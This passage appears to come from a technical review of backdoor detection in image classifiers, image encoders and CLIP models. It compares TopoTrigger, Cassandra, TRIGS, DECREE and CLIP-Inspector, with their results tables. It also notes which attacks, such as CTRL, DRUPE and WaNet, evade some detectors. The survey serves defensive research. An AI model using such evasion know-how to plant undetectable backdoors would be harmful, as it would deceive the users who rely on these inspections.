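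The search can drop one part of the trigger, fill the gap between the parts, or make one part faint. At a mask value of 0.3, a separate part adds only 10 · 0.3² = 0.9 to the penalty. Dropping a part doesn't harm detection if the other part can activate the backdoor alone, as cropped triggers often did in tests by Xiang and colleagues. If the network needs both parts, the search has to either fill the gap, which may hide the object, or return a patch unrelated to the trigger.

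There is little direct evidence on such triggers. Hu and colleagues tested squares, polygons and colour filters. Guo and colleagues included the Trojan Watermark model, whose trigger consists of text and a symbol. TABOR detected the backdoor, as Neural Cleanse had without any penalty on shape, but TABOR's restored patch again matched the trigger poorly.

### Several candidates and a trained judge

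Unlike Neural Cleanse, the search with the topological prior doesn't aim for a particular class. It starts from an image of class c and minimises

f(c, x′) + L(div) + 10 · L(topo) + R(m)

where f(c, x′) is the probability that the model still gives to the original class. This avoids a separate search for every possible target, but the image may drift to the nearest class instead of the attacker's.

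Hu and colleagues therefore run the search several times, three in most experiments, and add a diversity loss. For the i-th candidate it is

L(div) = −Σ ‖m · δ − m(j) · δ(j)‖₂, summed over the earlier candidates j

The loss falls as the new candidate moves further from the earlier ones in colour or position, so the search is less likely to find the same patch again.

A small neural network then uses the candidate triggers to score the model. Its inputs for each candidate are the prediction and diversity losses, the share of pixels covered, the mask's average position and spread, the topological loss, and the number and sizes of the pieces. The network processes each candidate separately, averages the results and converts the average into a single score. The defender trains it on reference models known to be clean or backdoored. Colour filters have no mask to keep compact, so the method searches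 for them separately, without the topological loss.

Reese and colleagues call the method TopoTrigger and describe its results as significantly better than other published work of the time. The table gives the AUCs that Hu and colleagues report. The first two collections each have 200 models with square triggers, and each TrojAI round has 1,000 to 1,104 models.

| Models | Neural Cleanse | TABOR | Topological prior |
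|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| TrojAI round 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| TrojAI round 2 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.87 |
| TrojAI round 3 | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| TrojAI round 4 | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.92 |

TABOR found every target class in its own test but was close to chance in the last two rounds. The comparison is uneven because the new method was trained on hundreds of labelled models, while Neural Cleanse and TABOR test each model separately. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this explains part of the new method's advantage.

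### How much the two losses add

The ablation on round 4 removed one loss at a time and varied the number of reference models. The table gives the AUC.

| Reference models | Full method | Without topological loss | Without diversity loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 50 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| 200 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| 400 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
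| 800 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.85 |

The topological loss adds 0.03 to 0.06. The reported standard deviations are about as large, but the gain appears in every row and is always slightly larger than the gain from doubling the number of reference models. A shape penalty can therefore modestly improve backdoor detection as well as the patch's appearance. Even without this loss, the method reached 0.89, far above the older detectors. That version still penalised spread through R(m), so the ablation measures the benefit of connectedness, not of compactness in general.

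The topological loss also reduced the number of steps needed to find a reasonable patch from about 50 to 30. Hu and colleagues show examples of patches that are visibly more compact, but they don't measure how much the patches overlap with the planted triggers.

Removing the diversity loss reduced performance more, by between 0.07 and 0.09, but that version also produced only one candidate per search instead of three. Two candidates with the diversity loss and the full set of reference models gave 0.89. No test used three candidates without the diversity loss, so the gain could come from having more candidates.

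K-Arm, which chooses the classes to search by how small their patches are and how fast the patches shrink, did about as well as the topological prior without using a topological loss. Both had accuracies between 0.89 and 0.91 in the four rounds, although their evaluations differed slightly.

For a user without reference models, the benefit is much less certain. When Hu and colleagues replaced the trained network with the outlier test from Neural Cleanse, the AUC on round 4 fell from 0.92 to 0.63, compared with 0.58 for Neural Cleanse. They did not repeat the ablation in this setting, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 0.05 difference, if any, is due to the topological loss. They call the results of all the methods without reference models unsatisfactory, and argue that detectors will have to learn from labelled collections such as TrojAI's to keep up with new attacks.

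## Training a second network to read perturbation maps: Cassandra and TRIGS

Hu and colleagues chose a short list of measurements to give their trained network for each candidate trigger, such as its area and number of pieces. Cassandra and TRIGS instead let a second neural network learn most of the useful features from perturbation maps. They compute these maps for many reference models, label each model as clean or backdoored, and train the network to use the maps to distinguish the two groups. This removes the anomaly index and its threshold of 2, but the verdict now depends on how closely the reference models resemble the suspect one.

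### The universal perturbations in Cassandra

In *Cassandra*, Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020) expect a backdoor to have two effects. It should move the network's decision boundaries (the borders between images assigned to different classes) closer to clean images, so that a smaller universal perturbation can cross them. It should also make the network more sensitive to local patterns, so that part of the perturbation resembles the trigger.

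To compute the perturbation, the program finds the direction of the nearest decision boundary for a batch of clean images and takes a small step towards it. It refines the same perturbation over further batches and stops when 80% of the images are misclassified or after a maximum number of steps. It does this once with a limit on the L∞ norm, the largest change to any pixel value, and once with a limit on the L2 norm. The search has no target class, so the amount of computation doesn't grow with the number of classes.

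The journal version of *Cassandra* (Zhang, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) justifies the first effect with the same shortcut argument as Neural Cleanse. But that argument limits the number of pixels that must change, whereas Cassandra's L∞ limit restricts how much each pixel can change. A patch that turns dark pixels white may far exceed that limit. The perturbation also only has to produce a wrong answer, and the easiest one to produce may not be the attacker's target class. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether the maps of backdoored models look different.

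### The energy window

The 2020 version looks for the trigger by converting the perturbation to greyscale, sliding a window of 50 by 50 pixels across it and keeping the position with the largest L1 norm, which Zhang and colleagues call energy. The window covers 5% of a map of 224 by 224 pixels. A small network then reduces the window's 2,500 values to 256 features.

A second branch processes the entire map with MobileNetV3, a compact image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and takes the 1,280 features from its second-to-last layer. Together with one number for the attack difficulty, explained below, this gives 1,537 features for each of the two norms. A final layer turns all 3,074 features into a probability that the model has a backdoor.

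The window directly applies the compactness assumption, but it has weaknesses. An L∞ limit allows every pixel to change by the same maximum amount. If most pixels reach that maximum, all windows have nearly the same L1 norm and the choice between them is close to arbitrary. The window is also larger than a 28-by-28-pixel MNIST image, so it can't single out a region there unless someone enlarges the map first, and Zhang and colleagues don't describe doing this.

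The branch that reads the window is also large for the available data. Its layer sizes imply about 17 million weights. Round 0 of TrojAI has 200 models, and five-fold cross-validation leaves 160 of them for training. Even with ten perturbations per model, that is only 1,600 examples for each norm.

### Attack difficulty

The L1 norm of a perturbation says little about a model's robustness without the share of images it fools. Zhang and colleagues therefore define the attack difficulty as

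γ = E / S

where E is the L1 norm of the perturbation and S is its success rate. A perturbation with a norm of 800 that fools 80% of images has a difficulty of 1,000. One with a norm of 840 that fools 96% has a difficulty of 875, so the second model counts as easier to attack even though its perturbation is larger.

When the search succeeds, S lies between 0.8 and 1, so γ is at most 25% higher than E. The correction matters more when the search runs out of steps at a low success rate. For the handful of models plotted in the journal version, γ separates clean from backdoored models much better than the norm or the success rate does alone. Across all of TrojAI round 1, however, clean and backdoored models overlap heavily in a plot of norm against success rate.

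Cassandra also uses γ to identify the target class. For each class, it computes a perturbation towards that class with the fast gradient sign method, divides the perturbation's norm by its success rate to get γ, and applies the outlier test from Neural Cleanse. In one example, the test identified the target class from γ but not from the L1 norm. This is expected, because the standard form of the fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value by the same amount, so the norms are almost equal across classes and the differences in γ come only from the success rate. The example is therefore weak evidence about the mask norms in Neural Cleanse.

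On TrojAI round 1, this test gave the right answer for 70.0% of models when used alone and 88.1% when run only on models that the trained network had flagged. Neural Cleanse had already identified target classes in 2019, although Zhang and colleagues call Cassandra the first method to do so.

### Results by dataset

Zhang and colleagues trained 900 MNIST classifiers and took two collections of traffic-sign classifiers from TrojAI. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

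| Models | Number | Neural Cleanse | Cassandra |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two kinds of trigger | 900 | 76.6 | 94.4 |
| TrojAI round 0 | 200 | 67.5 | 92.5 |
| TrojAI round 1 | 1,000 | 74.0 | 92.0 |

This comparison is uneven in the same way as Hu and colleagues' comparison, because only Cassandra learned from labelled models. Zhang and colleagues say Neural Cleanse did poorly partly because a good threshold is hard to find.

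On the organisers' hidden test for round 0, Cassandra reached an AUC of 0.98, with a recall of 0.960 and a precision of 0.990. Recall and precision distinguish missed backdoors from false alarms, which an accuracy of 92% does not. If the hidden set contained 100 backdoored models, Cassandra would have detected 96 of them and raised about one false alarm.

In some MNIST experiments, the training and test models had different kinds of trigger. Accuracy was 90.0% after training on the first kind and testing on the second, and 91.7% the other way round. With the same kind in both sets, it was 93.3% and 91.7%. Each test set had only 60 models, so one model changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, and these differences mean little.

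### Testing the parts, and the end of the window

Zhang and colleagues tested several versions of the detector on round 0. The detector can compute one perturbation from all the clean images, or split them into ten batches, compute a perturbation for each and average the ten resulting probabilities.

| Maps given to the network | Accuracy without γ | Accuracy with γ |
|---|---|---|
| One L∞ perturbation | 77.5% | 82.5% |
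| Ten L∞ perturbations | 85.0% | 90.0% |
| Ten L∞ and ten L2 perturbations | 85.0% | 92.5% |

Using ten batches raises accuracy by 7.5 points, and γ raises it by 5 to 7.5. The L2 perturbations add nothing without γ and 2.5 points with it, a difference of one model in a test fold of 40. The detector is less sensitive to the search settings. Accuracy stayed between 87.5% and 92.5% across 15 combinations of L∞ limit and number of steps.

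Every variant in this experiment uses the energy window, so the experiment can't show whether looking for a compact region helps. The journal version provides indirect evidence because it drops the window and keeps only the MobileNetV3 features and γ. It reports 77.3% with one L∞ perturbation, for what appears to be round 0, and an improvement of 8.0 points with ten. The 2020 version, which used the window, reported 77.5% and 85.0%. Other details of the training also changed, but the nearly identical results suggest that the window contributed little.

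The journal version also adds Odysseus, a collection of more than 3,000 MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 classifiers. Zhang and colleagues report that Cassandra beat the earlier methods on five of six collections and came close to the best on the sixth, the CIFAR-10 part of Odysseus. A variant that needs no clean images starts from random noise and searches for a perturbation that strongly activates many layers of the network. It beat the earlier methods on four collections. On the TrojAI models, the standard version took 300 seconds per model, the variant took 216, and Neural Cleanse took 1,432.

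### Images that raise or lower a class score

Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed (2023), in *TRIGS*, compute their maps without clean images. The program starts from a random image x and changes all of its pixels to minimise

± f(i, x) + λ₁ · ‖x‖₂ + λ₂ · TV(x)

where f(i, x) is the score of class i before the softmax and TV is the total variation. With a plus sign, the search lowers the class score, and with a minus sign it raises it. Each search takes 200 steps. A model with K classes yields 2K images, so there are 20 for CIFAR-10 and 2,000 for ImageNet. Hussein and colleagues call this set of images the model's signature.

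In a backdoored model, adding the trigger is an easy way to raise the target class's score, so the image that raises that score should contain traces of the trigger. Adding the trigger may also be the easiest way to lower the score of any other class. In a ten-class model, traces could therefore appear in one of the ten images that raise a score and in nine of the ten that lower one.

The total variation penalty suppresses noise that would hide such traces. It favours smooth images, but doesn't require the trigger to be small or the rest of the image to stay unchanged. Hussein and colleagues say that TRIGS uses no rule of thumb about the nature of the trigger, but they assume that the attacker's trigger is small. Every backdoored model they used for training also had a small patch as its trigger. The formula therefore no longer includes the assumption that the trigger is small, but the training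 models may still introduce it.

### Eleven statistics for each pixel position

A second network could read the whole signature, which has 6,000 channels for an ImageNet model, counting three colour channels per image. TRIGS can instead summarise the values at each pixel position across the images with eleven statistics: the minimum, maximum, mean, standard deviation, median, 0.25 and 0.75 quantiles, and the counts in four histogram bins. It computes these for the images that lower a score, for those that raise one, and for both groups together, so the result has 33 channels whatever the number of classes.

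Suppose that, at one position in the corner, nine of ten greyscale images have a value of 0.9 and the tenth has 0.4. The mean is 0.85 and the standard deviation is 0.16. At a position where the ten values are spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.95, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.30. A patch that recurs in the same corner for most classes is therefore visible in the mean and standard deviation at those positions.

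Unlike the histograms of Pilipenko and colleagues, these statistics preserve pixel positions, but they don't record which class each value belongs to. A convolutional network, ResNeXt-50, then takes the 33 channels as an input image and classifies the model as clean or backdoored.

The statistics shrink the second network's input but don't reduce the computation needed to produce the signature. For an ImageNet model, the program still has to optimise 2,000 images for 200 steps each, or 400,000 image updates. Cassandra needs the same number of perturbations whether the model has ten classes or a thousand.

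### Results of TRIGS

Hussein and colleagues used two public collections of models, one for CIFAR-10 and one for Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. They made a third collection from an ImageNet vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of small squares. Each test set had 100 clean and 100 backdoored models. The table gives the AUC followed by the accuracy, both from the current version of the paper.

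| Detector | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal Litmus Patterns | 0.64 / 61% | 0.74 / 71% | not tested |
| K-Arm | 0.68 / 51% | 0.65 / 54% | 0.51 / 50% |
| MM-BD | 0.90 / 79% | 1.00 / 97% | 0.59 / 51% |
| TRIGS, images that raise a score | 0.60 / 57% | 0.93 / 83% | 0.73 / 66% |
| TRIGS, images that lower a score | 0.96 / 92% | 0.96 / 92% | 0.82 / 75% |
| TRIGS, all images | 0.95 / 90% | 0.98 / 93% | 0.94 / 87% |
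| TRIGS, pixel statistics | 0.99 / 96% | 1.00 / 99% | 0.84 / 76% |

The statistics work best on the two smaller tasks. On ImageNet the full set of images is clearly better, though 87% accuracy still means 26 errors in 200. Hussein and colleagues trained that version only three times because of the computation required, compared with ten times for the statistics. Adding histogram bins to the statistics helped slightly, while adding quantiles had no clear benefit.

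On all three tasks, images that lower a score do better than images that raise one. Hussein and colleagues find this surprising because earlier work on this kind of image had concentrated on raising scores. The number of images in which the trigger could appear might explain the advantage, but this doesn't fit all the results. Tiny ImageNet has twenty times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so the advantage should be greater there, but it is 0.03, compared with 0.36 on CIFAR-10.

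*Trojan Model Detection Using Activation Optimization* (Hussein, Janakiraman and AbdAlmageed, 2023), the first version of the paper, reports the same AUCs for TRIGS but weaker competing results. It gives K-Arm 0.48 on CIFAR-10, where the current version gives 0.68, and it omits MM-BD. Including MM-BD makes the advantage of TRIGS much smaller on the public collections. MM-BD needs no reference models, yet it matches the AUC of TRIGS on Tiny ImageNet and reaches 0.90 on CIFAR-10. The case for training a second network therefore depends largely on the transformers, where Hussein and colleagues suspect that MM-BD's basic assumption, that the target class has an unusually large score margin, may not hold.

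The current version also claims that TRIGS works when the inspector can only query the model, but it reports no experiment run without gradients.

### A baseline that did not reproduce

*Universal Litmus Patterns*, by Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, describes another trained detector, the first in the table. The method optimises a few input images together with a classifier that takes a model's scores for those images as input. After training, the inspector runs a suspect model on the images and needs neither gradients nor clean images. A verdict takes about 20 milliseconds.

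Kolouri and colleagues report an AUC of 1.00 on CIFAR-10 with ten patterns and 0.94 on Tiny ImageNet with five. Hussein and colleagues used the published code with the same numbers of patterns and averaged 0.64 on CIFAR-10 and 0.74 on Tiny ImageNet, over ten sets each. They write that they could not come close to the published results.

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap on CIFAR-10, because the standard deviation over the ten sets was 0.06 and the published score is six standard deviations above their average. The models may have differed, since Kolouri and colleagues describe 1,000 CIFAR-10 models and Hussein and colleagues used 1,200 from the public collection. But both groups tested on 200 models with triggers that the training models didn't contain, and Hussein and colleagues don't explain the gap. A detector that consists of trained weights can evidently be hard to rebuild from its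 code and description, so independent tests of TRIGS and Cassandra would be useful too.

### What the classifiers may have learned

A trained classifier can use any difference between the clean and backdoored reference models, including differences in how the models were made. As one precaution, Hussein and colleagues produced both their clean and backdoored ImageNet models by training the same transformer for one more epoch, so the classifier can't succeed just by recognising the extra training.

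The position of the trigger is harder to rule out. In the public CIFAR-10 collection, Kolouri and colleagues put every trigger in one of the four corners. The test models had new trigger patterns but the same four positions. Hussein and colleagues note that the trigger is clearly visible in the corners of a backdoored model's signature. Their classifier may have learned to recognise a trigger, or only to check whether the corners look unusual. Training it on models with corner triggers and testing it on models with triggers elsewhere would distinguish the two, but their paper doesn't include this test.

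The statistics did much worse than the full images on ImageNet, where the triggers were at random positions. If traces of the trigger appear at a different position in each image, they only slightly affect the statistics at any one position, but a network that reads the images separately could still find them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Tiny ImageNet triggers were also at random positions and the statistics had an AUC of 1.00 there. The ImageNet models have five times as many classes as the Tiny ImageNet models and a different architecture, and the experiments don't separate these possible causes.

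Every test trigger was also made the same way as the training triggers. For ImageNet, Hussein and colleagues enlarged a random 5 by 5 pattern of colours to 32 by 32 pixels. The results show that TRIGS can detect new examples of a familiar kind of trigger, but not whether it can detect triggers that cover the whole image. Kolouri and colleagues found that their own detector did worse when the size of the patch differed between training and testing. On traffic signs, its AUC was 0.83 after training on triggers of 7 by 7 pixels and testing on 5 by 5, and 0.80 with the sizes swapped. When the sizes matched, the AUC for five patterns ranged from 0.88 to 0.96.

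TRIGS detected the backdoors that Kolouri and colleagues had planted for a single source class in the models of the public collections. This is encouraging because Hussein and colleagues explain TRIGS with triggers that work on every class, and single-source backdoors are difficult for a standard Neural Cleanse search to find.

### When the reference models differ from the suspect

An inspector who makes reference models has to guess the architecture, the training data and the kind of trigger. Hussein and colleagues tested some wrong guesses on Tiny ImageNet, using the version of their method that relies on pixel statistics. The attacker trained on half of the dataset, and the defender had a separate 4% to 10%. For each amount of data, the defender trained 1,000 small ResNet models, each with its own 8-by-8-pixel trigger placed at random positions.

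When the suspect models had the same architecture, 6% of the data was enough for what Hussein and colleagues call excellent performance. The AUC fell to between about 0.8 and 0.9 when the suspect models were of the VGG type, an older design. Both types are convolutional, and no experiment trains the detector on convolutional networks and tests it on transformers.

Cassandra has the same weakness. Zhang and colleagues found that its accuracy was between 6.4% and 14.7% lower on average, depending on the collection, when the training and test models had different architectures than when both sets mixed architectures. An inspector can therefore reduce the problem by including many architectures among the reference models, but this requires more models, and an inspected model may still have a new architecture.

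The number of reference models matters too. Performance changed little when Hussein and colleagues reduced it from 1,000 to 250, especially if the defender had at least 8% of the data, but it could fall noticeably with 100. Training 250 models may be practical for a small network. For ImageNet, they trained the detector on 1,000 transformers, each of which had gone through 90% of the training set once. That amounts to 900 full passes through the data before any suspect model is examined. Users could share a collection of reference models to avoid repeating this training, but only if their own models resemble those in it.

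The learned threshold may transfer less well than the ranking. The tests with a different architecture report only the AUC, so they don't show whether a threshold chosen on ResNet models also suits VGG models. On CIFAR-10, K-Arm has an AUC of 0.68 but an accuracy of only 51%, about the same as guessing, which shows how much the threshold can matter.

Some settings also still have to be chosen by hand. Hussein and colleagues made the total variation weight ten times larger for Tiny ImageNet than for the other two datasets. For CIFAR-10, they used a step size 100 times larger and had to rescale the final images to a fixed mean and spread. An inspector with reference models can at least tune such settings on models known to be clean or backdoored, which a user of NeuronInspect or TABOR can't do.

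### Reference models without maps, and perturbations without a trained reader

Several later detectors use either a trained classifier or perturbation maps, but not both. *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) trains a linear classifier on the weights of clean and backdoored reference models, so it does not need to compute perturbations. The method also applies to language models.

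*Prompting the Unseen* (2024) adapts the suspect model to a new task by changing only the input, and measures how well this works. Backdoored models adapt less well, and their accuracy on the new task falls as the trigger gets larger. The classifier that detects them was trained on reference models whose only triggers were *BadNets* triggers. In experiments with 30 clean and 30 backdoored models each, it had a higher average AUC over nine attacks than the other defences. Reference models therefore don't always need to contain the attacker's kind of trigger, although 60 models per experiment is a small test.

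Other detectors use perturbations but not their spatial shape. *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (2025) starts from images that belong to none of the model's classes. It perturbs them to look more familiar to the model and measures how much the familiarity score rises. The rise should be larger in a backdoored model because the backdoor leaves blind spots in its decision boundaries. *Attack To Defend* (2024) also detects backdoors from a model's behaviour under adversarial attack. Neither detector needs the trigger to produce a compact region in a perturbation map.

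*DISTIL* (2025) returns to recovering the trigger. It uses gradients from the suspect classifier to steer a diffusion model, a network already trained to generate images from noise, until it produces a trigger-like pattern. The method relies on what the diffusion model has learned about plausible images instead of penalties on size and scatter, and it requires no collection of backdoored classifiers.

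## Image encoders and CLIP classifiers: DECREE and CLIP-Inspector

Every detector described so far inspects a classifier. Many users instead download an image encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers called a feature vector, and train their own classifier on top. Developers train such encoders on unlabelled or captioned images so that similar images get similar vectors. A backdoored encoder gives every image with the trigger nearly the same vector as a target the attacker chose, such as a picture of a truck. A classifier built on that encoder will tend to label all these images as trucks.

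An image encoder has no classes, so an inspector can't search for one patch per class and look for an outlier. One workaround is to train a classifier on the encoder and run Neural Cleanse on the classifier. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders*, on an encoder whose target was a picture of the digit one from SVHN. The anomaly index was 2.18 for a classifier of SVHN digits, just above the threshold of 2. It fell below the threshold for the two tasks that don't include the target, at 1.49 for traffic signs and 1.23 for STL-10, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles. An inspector doesn't know which task includes the target, so can't choose the right classifier to test.

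### One search for the whole encoder

DECREE, a detector by Feng and colleagues, looks for a patch that makes an encoder produce similar vectors for different images. It measures similarity by the cosine, which is 1 for two vectors that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. Across 1,024 CIFAR-10 images, adding a trigger raised the average similarity from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean encoder and from 0.24 to 0.99 in a backdoored one.

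With a mask m and a pattern δ, as in Neural Cleanse, the search is

minimise |m| subject to: average of cos(E(x′ₚ), E(x′_q)) > 0.99

where E is the encoder, x′ₚ and x′_q are two images with the same patch, and the average covers all pairs in a batch. No target appears in the formula. A patch that covers the whole image always meets the condition, because it makes all the images identical. The search can therefore succeed on a clean encoder too, and only the size of the patch reveals a backdoor. (Feng and colleagues define the mask the other way round, with 1 keeping the original pixel. Read literally, their formula would then favour large patches.)

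The score is the mask's L1 norm divided by the largest L1 norm an input can have:

score = |m| / |x̂|

Here x̂ is the input with that largest norm. For colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, the reported scores are consistent with a denominator of 32 · 32 · 3 = 3,072, so a recovered patch with a norm of 114 has a score of 0.037. DECREE flags the encoder if the score is below 0.1.

Feng and colleagues treat the 0.1 threshold as a limit on the trigger's share of the image. This is accurate only if the norm counts the mask once for each colour channel. If it counts each pixel once, 0.1 corresponds to a fully opaque trigger covering 30% of the image.

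### Results on 444 encoders

DECREE flagged 330 of 333 backdoored encoders and 2 of 111 clean ones, with an AUC of 0.998. The clean group is much larger than in the early tests of Neural Cleanse and NeuronInspect. However, Feng and colleagues included only strong backdoors. For example, when the target was an image, the trigger had to work on at least 99% of images given to the classifier built on the encoder.

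All three misses were CLIP encoders whose target was a set of captions containing the word "one". Feng and colleagues suggest that differently worded captions give the backdoor several targets, so the vectors of images with the trigger are less concentrated. They note that a slightly higher threshold would have separated this group, but an inspector wouldn't know that the target was text.

The main tests used a white square as the trigger. Further tests varied its size and colour, with five encoders for each variant. The average score rose from 0.012 for a 5 by 5 square to 0.049 for a 14 by 14 square, which covers 19% of the image. Green and purple squares of 10 by 10 pixels averaged 0.082 and 0.081, compared with 0.037 for white. Colour therefore mattered more than size in these tests, and the green and purple averages were below the threshold but close to it.

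DECREE's search took 16 to 20 seconds per encoder on CIFAR-10. Training a classifier for Neural Cleanse took over an hour, and inspecting it took another five to ten minutes. DECREE's scores also separated clean from backdoored encoders when Feng and colleagues used only STL-10 images to test encoders trained on CIFAR-10, although *BackdoorIDS* (2026) describes the method as relying on the encoder's training data.

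### Where the recovered patches lie

Feng and colleagues also show the patches recovered from one clean and one backdoored encoder in each of six settings. The planted trigger was always a white square in the bottom right corner. The patches from clean encoders spread over almost the whole image, while those from backdoored encoders use far fewer pixels, clustered towards that corner.

DECREE doesn't use this difference, because its decision depends only on the L1 norm, which ignores how the pixels are arranged. Feng and colleagues judged the clustering only by eye, so it is unclear how often it occurs among the 333 backdoored encoders. They also tested triggers in the centre and the upper left corner, which scored 0.044 and 0.040, but report only the size of those patches. If the pixels also gathered in those positions, this would be better evidence that the patch follows the trigger.

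A measure of clustering could hardly have improved an AUC of 0.998. It might help where size alone fails, but nobody has tested it on the attacks that DECREE misses.

### Attacks that DECREE misses

DECREE can detect a backdoor only if a small patch can imitate the trigger and the backdoor gives different images nearly the same vector. It missed CTRL, whose trigger covers the whole image and can't be imitated by a small patch. The CTRL encoder scored about 0.23. DECREE also missed SSL-Backdoor, a patch attack, which scored about the same. Feng and colleagues attribute this second miss to a weak backdoor, which worked on fewer than 10% of images.

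The second condition can fail even when the trigger is a compact patch. *DeDe* (Hou, Li and Yao, 2024) reports that DECREE detected two patch attacks but missed a third, DRUPE. In DRUPE, the vectors of images with the trigger mix with those of ordinary images instead of forming a tight group.

*SSL-Cleanse* (Zheng, Xue and colleagues, 2023) sorts the vectors of unlabelled images into clusters, which stand in for the missing list of classes. It treats each cluster as a possible target and runs one search for a patch with a small mask and another for a change of small total magnitude, which can spread over the whole image. It flags the encoder if either result is an outlier among the clusters. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, it classified 82.2% of encoders correctly on average. The method depends on finding a sensible number of clusters, and a standard algorithm found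 only 20 on that dataset.

### How CLIP becomes a classifier

CLIP has a text encoder as well as an image encoder, and developers train the two together so that an image and its caption get similar vectors. To use CLIP as a classifier, the user writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". If sᵢ is the cosine similarity between the image's vector and the text vector for class i, the probability of that class is

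p(i) = exp(sᵢ / τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ / τ)

where τ (tau) is a small number that CLIP learns during training. With τ = 0.01 and two classes whose similarities are 0.30 and 0.25, the first gets a probability of 99.3%.

A CLIP classifier has a list of classes, but the user can write any list, and the attacker's target may not be on it. *InverTune* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids a separate search for each class by computing one universal perturbation and checking which class the model then predicts much more often. For a backdoor that targets "mushroom", the share of images assigned to that class rose by 97 percentage points. The next largest rise was 2 points, for "agaric", a kind of mushroom. This method still requires the target to be among the classes being compared.

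### A faint perturbation for each class

*CLIP-Inspector*, from April 2026, deals with CLIP models that an outside provider has adapted by prompt tuning. The tuning leaves both encoders unchanged and trains a small extra network that adjusts the class texts for each image. The provider can hide a backdoor in that network, and DECREE would not detect it because the image encoder is clean.

For each candidate class c, the detector looks for a perturbation v that maximises the average over images x of

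l(c, x + v) − max l(k, x + v), subject to |v| ≤ 4/255 at every pixel value

where l is the model's score for a class and the maximum covers all classes k other than c. The perturbation thus has to raise the candidate's score above that of its strongest rival. It can use every pixel, but can't change any value by more than 4 of 255 brightness levels.

Maximising this margin produced stronger perturbations than simpler objectives. For the target class of one attack, its perturbations worked on 91% of images on average, compared with 81% for minimising the cross-entropy and 78% for raising the candidate's score alone.

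The search uses 1,000 unlabelled images that belong to none of the candidate classes. It doesn't need images from the user's task because these backdoors also work on unrelated images. When the search used only 100 images, the average success rate for the target class fell from 95% to 60%.

The detector then computes

score(c) = z(success rate of c) − z(average loss of c)

where the loss is the negative of the margin during the search, and z is the number of standard deviations above the mean of all classes. It standardises these scores once more and flags the model if the highest is at least 2.

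The success rate is informative here because the search runs for a fixed number of steps, whereas Neural Cleanse forces every class to reach 99%. In one backdoored model trained on Caltech101, a set of photographs of objects, the perturbation for the target class worked on 95% of images, compared with 28% for the best perturbation for any other class.

With 50 classes, a threshold of 2 would flag about two in three clean models if the scores followed a normal distribution, but the detector flagged only one of ten. The supplement to *CLIP-Inspector* mentions rejecting a high score because the perturbation worked on fewer than half of the images. Such a rule could explain why there were so few false alarms, but it isn't part of the published formula.

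### Results by attack

The main test covered ten datasets, with one clean model and four backdoored ones for each. CLIP-Inspector classified 47 of the 50 models correctly and had an AUC of 0.973. Flagging every model would have given 40 correct answers, so the AUC is more informative here than the accuracy. The three errors were one false alarm and two missed backdoors, all on datasets with classes that CLIP distinguishes poorly.

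The baselines were Neural Cleanse, which had an AUC of 0.495, and Tao and colleagues' Pixel Backdoor, which searches without a mask and had an AUC of 0.687. The table shows the number of models, out of ten, in which each method identified the target class.

| Attack | Trigger | CLIP-Inspector | Neural Cleanse | Pixel Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadCLIP | whole image, at most 4 levels per pixel value | 9 | 1 | 6 |
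| Blended | visible pattern mixed into the whole image | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| SIBA | 3% of pixels, at most 8 levels | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| WaNet | slight warping of the whole image | 8 | 1 | 2 |

In these 40 models, Neural Cleanse also flagged 121 wrong classes and Pixel Backdoor 45, while CLIP-Inspector flagged two. A scan of 50 classes took less than an hour with CLIP-Inspector, six hours with Neural Cleanse and eight with Pixel Backdoor.

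The inspector needs a list of candidate classes, which always included the target in these tests. That is realistic when the target is one of the user's own classes, but the results don't show what happens when the list omits it.

### Limiting the area or limiting the change

DECREE penalises the area of the patch but lets each pixel change completely, so it can reproduce a solid sticker exactly. CLIP-Inspector can change any number of pixels, but only faintly. It can therefore reproduce the BadCLIP trigger exactly but not a sticker, because turning a mid-grey pixel white takes a change of about 127 levels, over 30 times CLIP-Inspector's limit.

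But the limit applies to the recovered perturbation, and the planted trigger can exceed it. The Blended triggers changed some pixel values by 40 levels or more, and CLIP-Inspector still identified all ten targets. As with the chessboard triggers, a much fainter pattern was evidently enough for detection. None of the four attacks used a small opaque patch, so it is unknown whether this also holds for one. In a further test, the detector identified three backdoors planted in CLIP's image encoder, but their triggers were also blended patterns.

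An L1 penalty doesn't rule out faint, image-wide patterns, because it depends on the mask's opacity as well as its area. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, a white pattern with a mask value of 0.031 everywhere brightens mid-grey pixels by 4 levels. The mask's L1 norm is about 1,570, the same as that of an opaque patch covering 3% of the image. In practice, a strong penalty makes such patterns hard to recover. When Sun and colleagues increased the weight on mask size tenfold, the success rate of the recovered trigger fell from 90% to 10% for a blended trigger, from 91% to 20% for WaNet, and from 84% to 43% for a patch trigger.

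Neural Cleanse had an AUC of only 0.495 on these models, but on Caltech101 the mask it recovered for the target class was still smaller in the backdoored models than in the clean one. The mask's norm was 9,875 in the clean model and ranged from 575 (Blended) to 4,896 (WaNet) in the four backdoored ones. But the masks of other classes reached norms of 17,000 to 20,000, and Neural Cleanse identified the target in only one of the four models. At least on this dataset, much of the failure came from comparing the classes within one model.

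## The TrojAI tests and false alarms on clean models

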